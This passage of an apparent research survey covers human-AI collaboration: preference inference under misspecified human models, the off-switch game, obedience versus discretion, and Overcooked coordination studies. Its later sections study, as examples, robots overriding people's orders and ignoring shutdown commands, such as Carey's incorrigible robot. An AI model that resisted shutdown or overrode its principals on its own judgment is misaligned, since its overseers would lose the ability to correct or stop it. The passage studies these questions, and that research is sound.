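A partner who keeps playing the action picked in step 2 earns, on average, what they earned in the first M rounds. A consistent partner will learn to do at least about that well. For example, if both surgeons were cautious in the first few operations, the agent stays cautious, and the partner has good reason to stay cautious too.

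With payoffs between 0 and 1, N actions and K recorded pairings, lack of data adds at most

N<sup>2(M+1)</sup> · M · log K / K

to the average altruistic regret per round. The other terms in the bound depend on how closely the population meets the two conditions.

The data term depends on the length of the imitation phase, not the length of the whole collaboration. The agent doesn't need records of how to behave in round 100, because by then it has stopped imitating. Under the formula, with three actions and two rounds of imitation, the agent still needs about 176,000 recorded pairings to bring this term down to 0.1. With three rounds, it needs about 2.9 million. The population's members must also be able to reach a good joint result within those few rounds.

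*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) applies the same theory to assistants that people use for weeks or months. In its hypothetical example, a team lead named Alice keeps teaching an assistant to be more considerate, but it still sends terse messages and divides work unfairly. Her colleagues stop telling it about their personal constraints, it doesn't ask, and Alice eventually gives up on it.

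Records of people working together may contain nothing like this, because people who explain their constraints to a human colleague may have no reason to hide them. An assistant trained only to imitate those records may not have learned how to respond. Altruistic regret counts Alice's loss directly, but it uses the efficient equilibrium that is worst for the partner, so a low score doesn't mean she got the arrangement she would have liked best.

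### Inference needs a model of how the person learns

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who are still learning what they like. In each round, the person suggests an option and the robot chooses which one to carry out. Only the person sees how good the result was. If the person already knows their preferences and only makes random mistakes, the robot can carry out whatever they have suggested most often. On average, the robot will then make a limited number of mistakes, no matter how many rounds there are.

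The same robot can fail permanently with a person who is learning. Suppose a new dish turns out badly the first few times. A person who relies on past results goes back to an old favourite, and the robot soon cooks only that. The person never finds out that the new dish is usually better, and each further request for the favourite makes the robot more confident that the person prefers it.

A robot that models how the person learns tries out options for them, watches what they suggest, and settles on the best one. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can bring its average regret to zero with anyone who most often suggests the option with the best results so far.

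Even a poor learner can be very informative if the robot knows their learning rule. Someone who repeats an option after a success and switches at random after a failure will, when alone, keep returning to bad options forever. But the robot can infer from each suggestion whether the last attempt succeeded, so it can do as well as if it had seen every result itself.

People may also learn about the robot, for example when they have underestimated its inertia. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian and Tomizuka (2023) infer from demonstrations how a person's understanding changes with experience, and use the result to plan the robot's actions. They found that a robot can influence this learning in real interactions, but they describe the general problem as open.

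An exact model is much harder to obtain when the person is also modelling the robot. Bayesian predictions converge to the truth if the agent's hypotheses include it, a condition called a *grain of truth*. But the person's behaviour depends on what they believe about the robot, which depends on how the robot models them, and so on. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) construct agents that meet this condition for each other. The agents are idealised and consider every computable world, so the result shows that correct mutual prediction is possible in principle but doesn't provide a usable model of a person.

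A more practical method is to allow for changes without modelling their cause. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* allows for a partner who switches during an episode between strategies the agent has stored. This can help the agent notice that a person has stopped following recipes, but it doesn't show whether the agent's own behaviour was the reason.

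### A floor without coordination

A worst-case-robust policy doesn't need to predict how the person learns, but it may lose reward in every round as a result. In the matching game with ten actions, the maximin policy for all possible partners is to choose at random, which averages 0.1 per round with any partner, however many rounds they play. The two could score 1 per round by choosing the same action, but even a willing partner can't raise the average, because the agent's random choices give them no pattern to match.

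The result is very different if the stated set contains only people who learn by fictitious play. The agent can then repeat one action, and the person will match it from the second round on. This policy needs no inference and has a floor close to 1. But if the designers are wrong and the person always chooses some other action, the policy earns 0.

When the partner learns, an agent that never changes can do better than one that adapts. Suppose the robot and the person each copy the other's last action. If they start with different actions, they swap every round and never match.

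Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the two players different roles. The human's algorithm rarely changes its plan, and the assistant's algorithm keeps up with the changes. The bound on their joint shortfall grows with the number of changes. They also prove that this guarantee cannot extend to goals that change adversarially in response to the assistant's past actions.

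## Simulations in which the assumed model of the person is wrong

In the driving study by Swamy and colleagues, a robot car is in the middle of three lanes, with trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes. A simulated person drives behind it in the middle or left lane. The robot does best if it moves left in front of the person, who will slow down to avoid a collision. If it waits for the person to pass, it loses time. Swamy and colleagues first tried an easier task, in which the robot came up behind the person to make them change lanes. Most wrong predictions still led to the right plan in that task, so it could not distinguish good models from bad ones.

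The simulated person plans five steps ahead and replans after each step. They want to make progress, stay in the middle of their lane, keep away from other cars, and avoid sharp turns and hard acceleration. They also know what the robot is planning, which is a strong assumption. The robot learned in one of three ways:

- With theory-of-mind inference, it already knew what the person cared about and how they planned. It only had to learn how much weight they gave to each concern.
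- With a black-box model, a neural network learned to predict the person's actions from the recent movements of both cars and the robot's plan.
- With trial and error, the robot learned directly what to do and made no predictions about the person.

### A robot that never tries the right move

The inference model and the black-box model both started from recordings of the person driving alone, and their initial predictions were very similar. But the robot also needed to predict how the person would respond to changes in its own plan. The black-box model predicted almost no response, because the person's driving in the recordings had never depended on another car. The robot therefore found no benefit in merging and let the person pass. The inference model represented the person as wanting to avoid collisions, so it predicted that the person would make room, and the robot merged ahead from the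 start.

When the robot used inference, more data improved its score. The black-box model did not improve with recordings of the person near a car that held a constant speed, because the person reacted only mildly to that car. It also did not improve when the robot collected its own data. The robot did not expect to influence the person, so it waited, and each wait added another example of it having little influence. Because it never tried the move that would have corrected the model, more encounters of the same kind would not have helped.

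Swamy and colleagues then gave the black-box model recordings of a robot that already followed the ideal policy. They write that the model scored as well as inference, using about ten times as much data. But they report that the robot trained on these recordings still waited, on average, for the person to pass, so it is unclear how well it learned to merge. Learning by trial and error took several orders of magnitude more data and never came close to that score, partly because the robot also had to learn how cars move.

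Swamy and colleagues point out that if the inference model had started with no weight on collisions, and the data had shown no reactions to other cars, it would have failed in the same way as the black-box model. They also measure data in samples of recorded driving rather than encounters with the same person. The study therefore measures how much data a model needs before it is used, and gives little evidence about how the robot would adapt to one driver over time.

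### Eight drivers who do not fit the model

The researchers next changed the simulated driver in eight ways but left the robot's assumptions as they were.

| Altered driver | Difference from the assumed driver |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Cannot see cars in their blind spots |
| Lane prediction | Swerves out of the lane if the robot turns even slightly towards it |
| Short-sighted | Plans one step ahead instead of five |
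| Uneven distance | Minds cars in the same lane more than cars alongside |
| Limited control | Can turn and accelerate only half as hard |
| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in their blind spot |
| Panicking | Has limited control, and stops if a car is less than two car lengths behind |
| Aggressive | Tries to stay in front of the robot |

The inference model could not fit some of these drivers under any setting of its weights. A black-box model can in principle learn any of them, and here it received data from the ideal policy where possible. The inference model still did better at first. With enough data, the black-box model caught up in most cases but never did better, which surprised the researchers.

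Part of this result comes from the robot's own planning, which also looked only a few steps ahead. With the aggressive driver, the inference model wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down, which made merging look like the best choice. With an accurate prediction, the robot would have waited, because merging was not worthwhile within those few steps. But merging earned more reward over the whole drive, so the wrong prediction compensated for the robot's short planning. Some of the other altered drivers were slower, which made it easy to merge in front of them.

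In another environment, the two errors could add up instead. Swamy and colleagues expect black-box models to usually overtake inference with enough data of the right kind, though this did not happen in their study.

They also trained models on the original driver and tested them with the altered drivers, which is closer to what happens when a robot meets someone new. Inference did better with the slower drivers, the aggressive driver and the driver with an obstructed view. Both kinds of model did about as well as before with the lane-predicting and blind-spot-protective drivers. This suggests that inference is more useful when the robot has no data on the person it has just met.

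The study did not include a robot that prepares for the worst, so it cannot show whether inference with a wrong model is better or worse than that approach. Few studies since have made similar comparisons. *AToM* (2025) notes that researchers rarely test how different predictions of human movement affect a robot's plans. Its own model, which allows for people changing over repeated interactions, improved both the predictions and the plans.

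### How a small error in the model can distort the goal

A wrong model of a person can do more harm in an assistant that tries to give people what they want than in the robot car. The car needed only predictions that led to good moves, but the assistant also needs to know people's goals. In one of the grid worlds used by Chan and colleagues, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they do not look far enough ahead to notice a better one. A robot that assumes the person's choices are noisily rational concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the better one.

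Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters whether a robot with a nearly correct model will infer a nearly correct goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it may not. Their negative result concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as the angle of a joystick. Suppose a robot has recorded the exact angles a person chose. That person could behave almost exactly as the robot assumes, but be much more likely to choose those precise angles under their true goal than the robot's model predicts. The extra probability can be confined to such narrow ranges around those angles that it hardly changes the person's behaviour overall. But the robot has seen only the recorded angles, so its estimate of the goal can be badly wrong.

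Real people are unlikely to have peaks in exactly the wrong places. Hong and colleagues therefore also prove a positive result for behaviour that changes more smoothly with the goal. Roughly, if making chocolate more valuable has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, making it more valuable still must not reverse this. Let θ be the numbers that describe the person's goal, and θ̂ the robot's estimate. Then

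E‖θ̂ − θ‖<sup>2</sup> ≤ (2/c) · D

Here D measures how far the person's actual behaviour is from the assumed behaviour in the situations they encounter, and c measures how strongly the smoothness condition holds. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error. The number of observations does not appear in the formula, so only a better model can lower this limit.

In simulations with people who planned only a short way ahead or underestimated chance, the error in the robot's estimate of their goal rose gradually with the error in its model of them. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. A robot that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they wanted to land. Its estimate steadily improved as the researchers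 made its model more like the real players.

This is encouraging, but the robot had to infer only one number, the position of the pad. The researchers also combined all ten players into one model, so they did not test whether the robot could learn an individual's habits.

### Which errors matter

Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they conclude that a very mild error in the assumed model of the person can cause a very large error in the inferred goal. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring goals from behaviour.) They also object to how Hong and colleagues measure the error in the goal. A robot that doubles all the values in a person's goal gets the numbers far wrong but makes the same choices, whereas reversing the signs of values that are all close to zero changes the numbers only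 slightly but leads to the opposite choices. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one goal fits the data best, which is rarely true.

The earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which errors are harmless when a robot has unlimited data. A robot that assumes noisily rational choice can still work out the best policy for anyone who chooses the best action more often than any other in each situation, regardless of the pattern of their other mistakes. If the robot instead assumes that people always act optimally, it has no protection against any error in that assumption.

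A wrong value of β is even less of a problem when there are enough data. Suppose someone with β = 1 takes the right packet 73% of the time because it is worth 1 more to them than the wrong one. A robot that assumes β = 5 would eventually conclude that the difference is only 0.2. It would still rank every plan correctly, but it might go wrong if it compared that 0.2 with something on a different scale, such as the cost of interrupting the person. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats a wrong noise level as a change of scale, as long as the rescaled goal is among those the robot considers. The overconfidence that a high β causes after a few observations is therefore temporary in this case.

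A wrong assumption about how people value the future can do lasting damage. In this constructed example, a snack is worth 6 to someone and a cooked meal is worth 10, but the meal takes five steps to prepare. The person discounts by 20% per step, so the meal is worth only 3.28 to them at the start, and they usually take the snack. The robot knows β and the value of the meal but assumes a discount of 5% per step, so it calculates that the meal is worth 7.74 to them at the start. To explain how often they choose the snack, it must infer that the snack is worth 10.46.

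The robot would then bring the snack even if the meal were ready, and if it could overrule orders, it might ignore a request for the meal. Another year of watching the same choice would only make it more certain of 10.46. Hong and colleagues' positive result allows for errors like this. For a wrong discount rate, their limit on D grows in proportion to the difference between the true and assumed rates, but it is a hundred times higher if the person and the model both look ten times further ahead.

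### Behaviour that fits every goal

The robot in the snack example could avoid its mistake if it could learn the person's biases and goals together. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. Suppose someone who is making a salad always comes back from the cupboard with chocolate. These explanations all fit:

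| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Chocolate | They take what they want |
| Anything but chocolate | They always take what they want least |
| Nothing in particular | They take chocolate whatever they want |

The general proof describes a person by a goal R and a planner p, a rule that turns any goal into a policy. For every policy π and every goal R, some planner gives p(R) = π, such as one that ignores the goal and always produces π. The proof assumes that the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to observe.

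This is also a problem for worst-case design. If the designers list every goal that fits the behaviour, any policy they choose will have a regret of at least half the possible maximum for one of those goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do, does not help here. Reversing both the goal and the planner gives an explanation that is almost as simple as the original, and the explanation that "they just do what they do" is among the simplest of all. They also argue, without a formal proof, that the explanation most people would accept is more complex, because it has to describe hundreds of human biases and how strong each one is.

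The paper illustrates the problem with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls instead of folding. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the better hand. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help an observer tell which she wants, but only if the observer already assumes something about how she turns her wishes into actions.

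The usual reply is that people do have such knowledge about each other, and designers can build it into the robot. If the robot assumes that people choose better options more often, it can rule out the second and third explanations for the chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that assumptions like this are the right approach, but argue that the robot cannot get them from observation.

Researchers have tried several sources of extra information. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour in many similar tasks but, as Hong and colleagues report, found this difficult without prior knowledge. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns the link between behaviour and goals, but needs training examples in which the goal is already known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes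 the reverse approach, in which researchers assume the goal, such as winning a game, and infer the player's beliefs from their choices. Asking people about their values does not fully solve the problem either, because their answers can change with the order of the questions.

### What more observation can correct

More data can correct for wrong parameter values when the model has the right form. In simulations for *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026), an observer inferred values by watching someone learn which of several options was best. When the observer was wrong about how uncertain this person had been at the start, its errors were largest early on and generally shrank over 2,000 rounds. An error remained when the observer assumed the wrong form of decision rule.

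How much an observer can learn also depends on the kind of person it watches. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study someone whose average regret falls to zero as they learn. An observer can find this person's best option by assuming it is whatever they chose last. But no method is guaranteed to find how much they prefer it, because their choices stop revealing this once they settle on a favourite. If the person instead keeps making noisily rational mistakes, how often they make each one reveals how much they value the alternatives.

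More data cannot supply a missing hypothesis, such as the one the kitchen robot lacked when it mistook a learner for a recipe cook.

More data also cannot help an observer tell apart two explanations that predict exactly the same behaviour. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *From Observation to Intervention* for people who misjudge their own experiences. Suppose one dish turns out well on 80% of evenings and another on 40%, but the person remembers half of the bad evenings as good. To them, the dishes seem to succeed 90% and 70% of the time. They will choose exactly as an unbiased person would if the real rates were 90% and 70%, so an observer who sees only their choices can do no better than guess which explanation is true, however long it watches.

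In this example both explanations favour the same dish, so the confusion may not matter. But if the person also misremembers enough of the good evenings as bad, they may come to prefer the worse dish. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that for the standard models of behaviour, ambiguity between several goals that fit the person's behaviour is harmless while the robot stays in the same environment, but can lead to wrong choices in a new one. A mistake may therefore go unnoticed during a long collaboration on one task and appear only when the task changes.

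An observer can sometimes learn more by intervening. Biechy and colleagues study confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results from options they already trust. Their observer makes a trusted option fail several times in a row, until an unbiased person would give it up but a biased person would keep choosing it. The number of failures needed is finite, and the observer can calculate it in advance if it knows how much the person trusts the option. In a kitchen, the test would require deliberately spoiling several dinners. It also can't detect bias in someone who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure, because they react to the failures just as an unbiased person would.

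## Whether to follow orders that may be mistakes

A robot can follow a person's orders literally without any model of the person, but it then carries out their mistakes too. A robot that infers what the person wants can avoid some of these mistakes, but only by sometimes overriding an order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches on manual driving by accident.

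### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a robot would let a person stop it. The robot has a plan that is worth U to the person. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The game has at most two moves:

1. The robot carries out the plan, switches itself off, or proposes the plan and waits.
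2. If the robot waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Both receive U if the plan goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. Compared with the best the robot could do without asking, waiting gains

Δ = E[p(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where p(U) is the probability that the person lets a plan of value U go ahead. If the person always chooses correctly, they stop every harmful plan and no good ones. The robot then never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever it thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem on free evidence.

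*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for someone. The assistant thinks the hotel's value to that person is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that the person approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average, 8 more than booking without asking.

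Now suppose the assistant is more certain that the person will like the hotel, and puts its value between −10 and 90. Booking averages 40 and asking averages 0.9 × 45, or 40.5, so the gain from asking shrinks to 0.5.

### How mistakes reduce the gain

If the person gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking averages 40.5 − 41ε in the second case, so the assistant should book without asking if the person is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. In the first case, asking averages 18 − 26ε, so the assistant should keep asking until the error rate passes 31%. An assistant that learns about someone over many trips may therefore stop asking, even though the person makes no more mistakes than before.

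The kind of mistake also matters. Noisily rational people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With such a person, the more certain assistant should keep asking until about 8% of their answers are wrong. For this kind of person, and a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ<sup>2</sup>, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

Δ = σ<sup>2</sup> · E[p′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

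The first term is the robot's uncertainty multiplied by how strongly the person's approval depends on the plan's value. The second is the size of the plan's expected value multiplied by the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the person might choose wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this conclusion in some cases. For example, a car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

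Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more plans to choose from.

### Obedience and the worst case

The table applies the worst-case criteria to the hotel whose value is between −10 and 90. The lowest payoff and largest regret are each averaged over the person's random mistakes, using the least favourable value in that range.

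| What the assistant does | Average payoff | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books without asking | 40 | −10 | 10 |
| Asks someone who is wrong 5% of the time | 38.45 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Asks someone who is always wrong | −0.5 | −10 | 90 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 90 |

If a person is wrong 5% of the time, an assistant that maximises its average payoff makes the booking without asking. An assistant that uses minimax regret asks first, and one that uses maximin does nothing.

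If the person might always be wrong, asking has no advantage under either worst-case criterion. Obedience is therefore not robust in the worst case unless designers can rule out harmful orders. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related distinction between a corrigible agent, which lets people with legitimate authority correct it or shut it down, and a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one.

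Giving extra weight to bad outcomes can also make an agent less willing to listen. Neth points out that such agents sometimes avoid free information because it might mislead them.

### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

So far, the person has known everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the person doesn't, a robot may do better by not asking, even if the person is perfectly rational. In the paper's example, an assistant has code to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

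| Computer | Payoff from running old code | Payoff from running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on an old computer and approve on a new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. The pair can average 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Old code does little harm on the wrong computer, but the person can't tell when the assistant is proposing to run it.

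Garber and colleagues found games in which giving the person more information makes the assistant ask less often under the best joint policy. *Human Control* (2023) gives sufficient conditions for a robot that learns people's preferences to shut down when it should. These include the robot knowing what the person has observed and the person never requesting an unnecessary shutdown.

### Obedience over many orders

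The off-switch game has only one decision, but Milli and colleagues study a robot that receives a series of orders and learns from them what the person wants. They measure its obedience (the probability that it follows an order) and how much more reward it gets than a robot that always obeys.

In this constructed example, a person always prefers the same one of two dishes. That dish is worth 10 to them and the other is worth 0, but they order the wrong one by mistake on 20% of evenings. An obedient robot averages 8 per evening. An inferring robot starts with no information about which dish they prefer, cooks the one they have ordered more often so far, and follows the latest order if there is a tie.

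| Evening | Orders the inferring robot follows | Its average payoff that evening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 8 |
| 3 | 84% | 8.96 |
| 5 | 81% | 9.42 |
| After many evenings | 80% | 10 |

Milli and colleagues prove that in every round, a robot that makes the best use of past orders does at least as well on average as an obedient one, because it can always choose to obey. Obeying every time is best only if the person never makes mistakes. The proof assumes that the robot's starting probabilities and its model of the person are correct.

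As the robot learns, it ends up following only the orders that are best for the person. It eventually gains more from overriding people who make more mistakes, but their orders are less informative, so the gain takes longer to appear. Milli and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with ten possible actions per order. They did not compare the robot with a policy designed for the worst case or test it with real people.

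They also found an advantage in a simpler method, maximum likelihood, which ignores the starting probabilities and picks the goal that makes the person's orders most likely. When the person is noisily rational, a robot using this method obeys the first order as long as that order would be the best choice for some goal. Its actions also don't depend on the value it assumes for β. The robot that is optimal on average may disobey the first order, and may act differently if its β is wrong.

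### When the model leaves something out

Suppose instead that the person in the two-dish example never makes a mistake. On 20% of evenings, at random, they expect a guest who can't eat the usual dish, so they order the other one. The inferring robot's model doesn't include guests. The robot sees the same mix of orders as before and becomes just as sure of what the person prefers. It eventually cooks the usual dish every time and averages 8, while the obedient robot now earns 10 every evening.

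In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, each action had several features that the person might care about. When the robot's model lacked some of these features, it obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but still eventually gained the full benefit of overriding mistakes. The paper therefore recommends including too many features rather than too few.

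Its proposed check for missing features relies on how a maximum-likelihood robot treats a first order. Suppose such a robot scores meals using only a weighted sum of price and cooking time. Soup is cheap and quick, a roast is expensive and slow, and pasta is exactly halfway between them on both. No choice of weights makes pasta the single best meal. If the person orders pasta because the other two contain onions, the robot's two features cannot explain the order.

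To use the check, the robot obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had received. If it would have disobeyed more than a small share of them, its model probably lacks something, and it keeps obeying from then on. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when no features were missing.

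The check would not detect the missing guest, because each order, taken alone, fits one of the two preferences. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes another failure, in which a robot mistakes two different actions for the same one and always performs the worse version. The person seems to order the same action every time, so the robot's predictions appear perfect and it passes the check. It can then keep doing the wrong thing indefinitely, and if the better action was to shut down, it will never do so.

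### How much discretion to allow

Those who favour more discretion argue that a robot which has learned a lot about someone wastes that knowledge if it carries out an obvious mistake. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) compares such a robot to a guide dog, which refuses to walk into traffic even when its handler tells it to. In its model, the robot keeps in mind a lasting goal, such as the handler's safety. It interprets the current order, infers how the handler plans to carry it out, and checks whether that plan conflicts with the lasting goal or the goal of the order. If it does, the robot can suggest another plan, ask a question or, if necessary, override the order. For example, it might suggest a different route several streets before a dangerous crossing.

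Refusing an order can also go wrong. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) describes "safety traps", in which an assistant keeps avoiding harm but never achieves what the person wanted.

Those who favour obedience as the default worry that the robot will become more confident in a wrong model. In the guest example, the robot takes each new order for the other dish as one more mistake, along with any protest it can explain as an error. In Carey's example, a robot has a 10% chance of a programming error in its goal. In half of those cases, it ignores an order to shut down and loses 50. That lowers the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the robot can earn when it works properly. If the programmers instead build in a rule that it must obey shutdown orders, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. The rule fails if the robot can avoid situations in which the person can give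 the order.

Neth adds that the robot's uncertainty about people's preferences was supposed to protect against designers who specify the wrong goal. If people's answers can be misleading, that protection depends on the robot's starting probabilities, which may be just as hard to specify as the goal. Mistakes are more serious when they are permanent. Neth's example is a robot so sure of its plan to stop climate change that it turns the sky orange without asking.

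For such reasons, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) puts safety goals, including obedience to shutdown orders, in a separate set that always takes priority over the task. The robot then doesn't need to be unsure of the person's preferences to defer. By contrast, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) keeps the original approach and proves that, when people make mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper leaves repeated interactions for future work.

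The two sides are closer than they may seem. Mirsky wants clear limits on when a robot may disobey, with human designers in ultimate control. Milli and colleagues think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable. Their theorem supports giving a robot more discretion as it receives more orders, but only if its model includes what the person cares about, and a long record of orders isn't enough to show that it does.

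A robot can also question an order and let the person insist. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) assumes a chain of command through which the user can override the machine's objection. In the two-dish example, suppose the robot already knows the usual dish, questions any order for the other one, loses 1 point each time it does so, and always gets a correct reply. It averages 9.8 points whether the unusual orders are mistakes or meant for guests. Obeying averages 8 if they are mistakes and 10 if they are for guests, while overriding the order averages 10 and 8. The maximum regret is therefore 0.2 for questioning and 2 for either alternative. Questioning is less useful when the person is likely to repeat the mistake or when there is no time to ask.

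## Cooking-game experiments with adaptive and one-policy agents

Overcooked is a 2016 video game in which players run a kitchen together. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) turned a simplified version into a test of how well an agent works with people, and many later studies use the same test. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and carry it to a serving point. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The five original kitchens require different kinds of coordination.

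| Kitchen | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a small space and easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | One cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver soup |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks have to get past each other on a circular path |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Each cook can work alone, but passing onions over the central counter saves a long walk |

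### Why practice with copies is not enough

Many well-known game-playing agents learned by playing against copies of themselves, which trains them to expect the other player to choose well. This works in competitive games because an opponent's mistakes only help the agent. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent in a competitive game chooses a move that guarantees it 3 points, and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the agent goes for 8 points because it assumes its partner will also choose well, but gets 1, the lowest payoff in the game, when the partner makes a mistake.

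In Asymmetric Advantages, agents that had practised only with copies of themselves always used the top pot. People used both pots, so an agent could wait for soup from the top pot while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, these agents usually stuck to one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

### Human data or varied partners

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a neural network to imitate the players. They then trained an agent to play as well as possible with this black-box model. Sixty people recruited online each played with a single agent, one 400-step game per kitchen. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the human model scored higher than two agents trained without human data. In the other two kitchens, it scored about as well as the better of those agents.

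Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. The researchers suspect that people adapted to the other agents, which the simulated person could not do. For example, people may have learned which way an agent always carried its soup and kept out of its path.

They also tested an agent that planned its moves using the human model. It did well when the model exactly matched its simulated partner. With a partner modelled on different recordings, it could get stuck in loops and do much worse. So even with a model built from real human data, an agent can do badly if the model doesn't match its partner.

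The Fictitious Co-Play agent built by Strouse and colleagues used no human data. Its 96 training partners were 32 agents, each saved before training, halfway to its final score, and when fully trained. Including the less skilled versions greatly improved its results. The agent and an untrained partner delivered 8.6 soups per game, compared with 1.0 when the agent had practised only with fully trained partners. When the partner was a model of human play, they delivered 10.6 soups, compared with 4.7.

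In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games, with the partner and kitchen changing in random order. They delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with an agent trained with Carroll and colleagues' method. One participant wrote that some of the other partners seemed to "get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

Later researchers varied the training partners' conventions more deliberately. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with agents in Coordination Ring. On average, they scored higher with an agent trained on varied conventions than people did with an expert human partner.

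### What the average leaves out

Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent to do well on average rather than in the worst case, although researchers often call such agents robust. It samples its 96 partners equally often, so an agent that did equally well with all of them would lose only about 1% of its average score if it then failed completely with one. The maximin training that Villin and colleagues used in the same game would give that partner much more weight.

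*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a failure in a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. A person wanted to make tomato soup, but the Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored this and added onions, which made the soups worthless.

An average over a few dozen people can easily miss rare failures, so in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) wrote short tests like those programmers use to check software. Each test has an obvious right answer, such as taking over when the partner stops moving, or stepping aside for a partner who insists on delivering a soup. None of the trained agents scored above 65%.

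The researchers also used theory-of-mind models, but as simulated partners in training rather than as part of the agent. These partners could differ in how many tasks ahead they planned, how often they paused or made mistakes, and whether they took the other cook into account. Training with one such partner made the agent better at handling unusual situations than training with one that imitated people. The benefit mostly disappeared when the researchers started training games from situations in recordings of people. Training with 20 different theory-of-mind partners gave worse results than training with 20 imitations of people, perhaps because the partners were too varied for the agent to learn to work with all of them.

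Starting from recorded situations improved the test results, but the average score with simulated partners stayed the same or fell. An agent can therefore become more reliable in unusual cases without doing better on average. But the tests measure an average success rate, so passing most of them does not guarantee a minimum score with every partner.

Knott and colleagues checked their tests with a hand-programmed theory-of-mind planner. It scored 86% on unusual situations, 95% on unusual partners, and, despite having almost no memory, 75% on tests that required remembering what the partner had done. This suggests that planning from sensible assumptions can work in situations a trained agent has never met. However, the planner's designers also wrote the tests, so both may reflect the same ideas about good play.

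### A signalling game with a safe option

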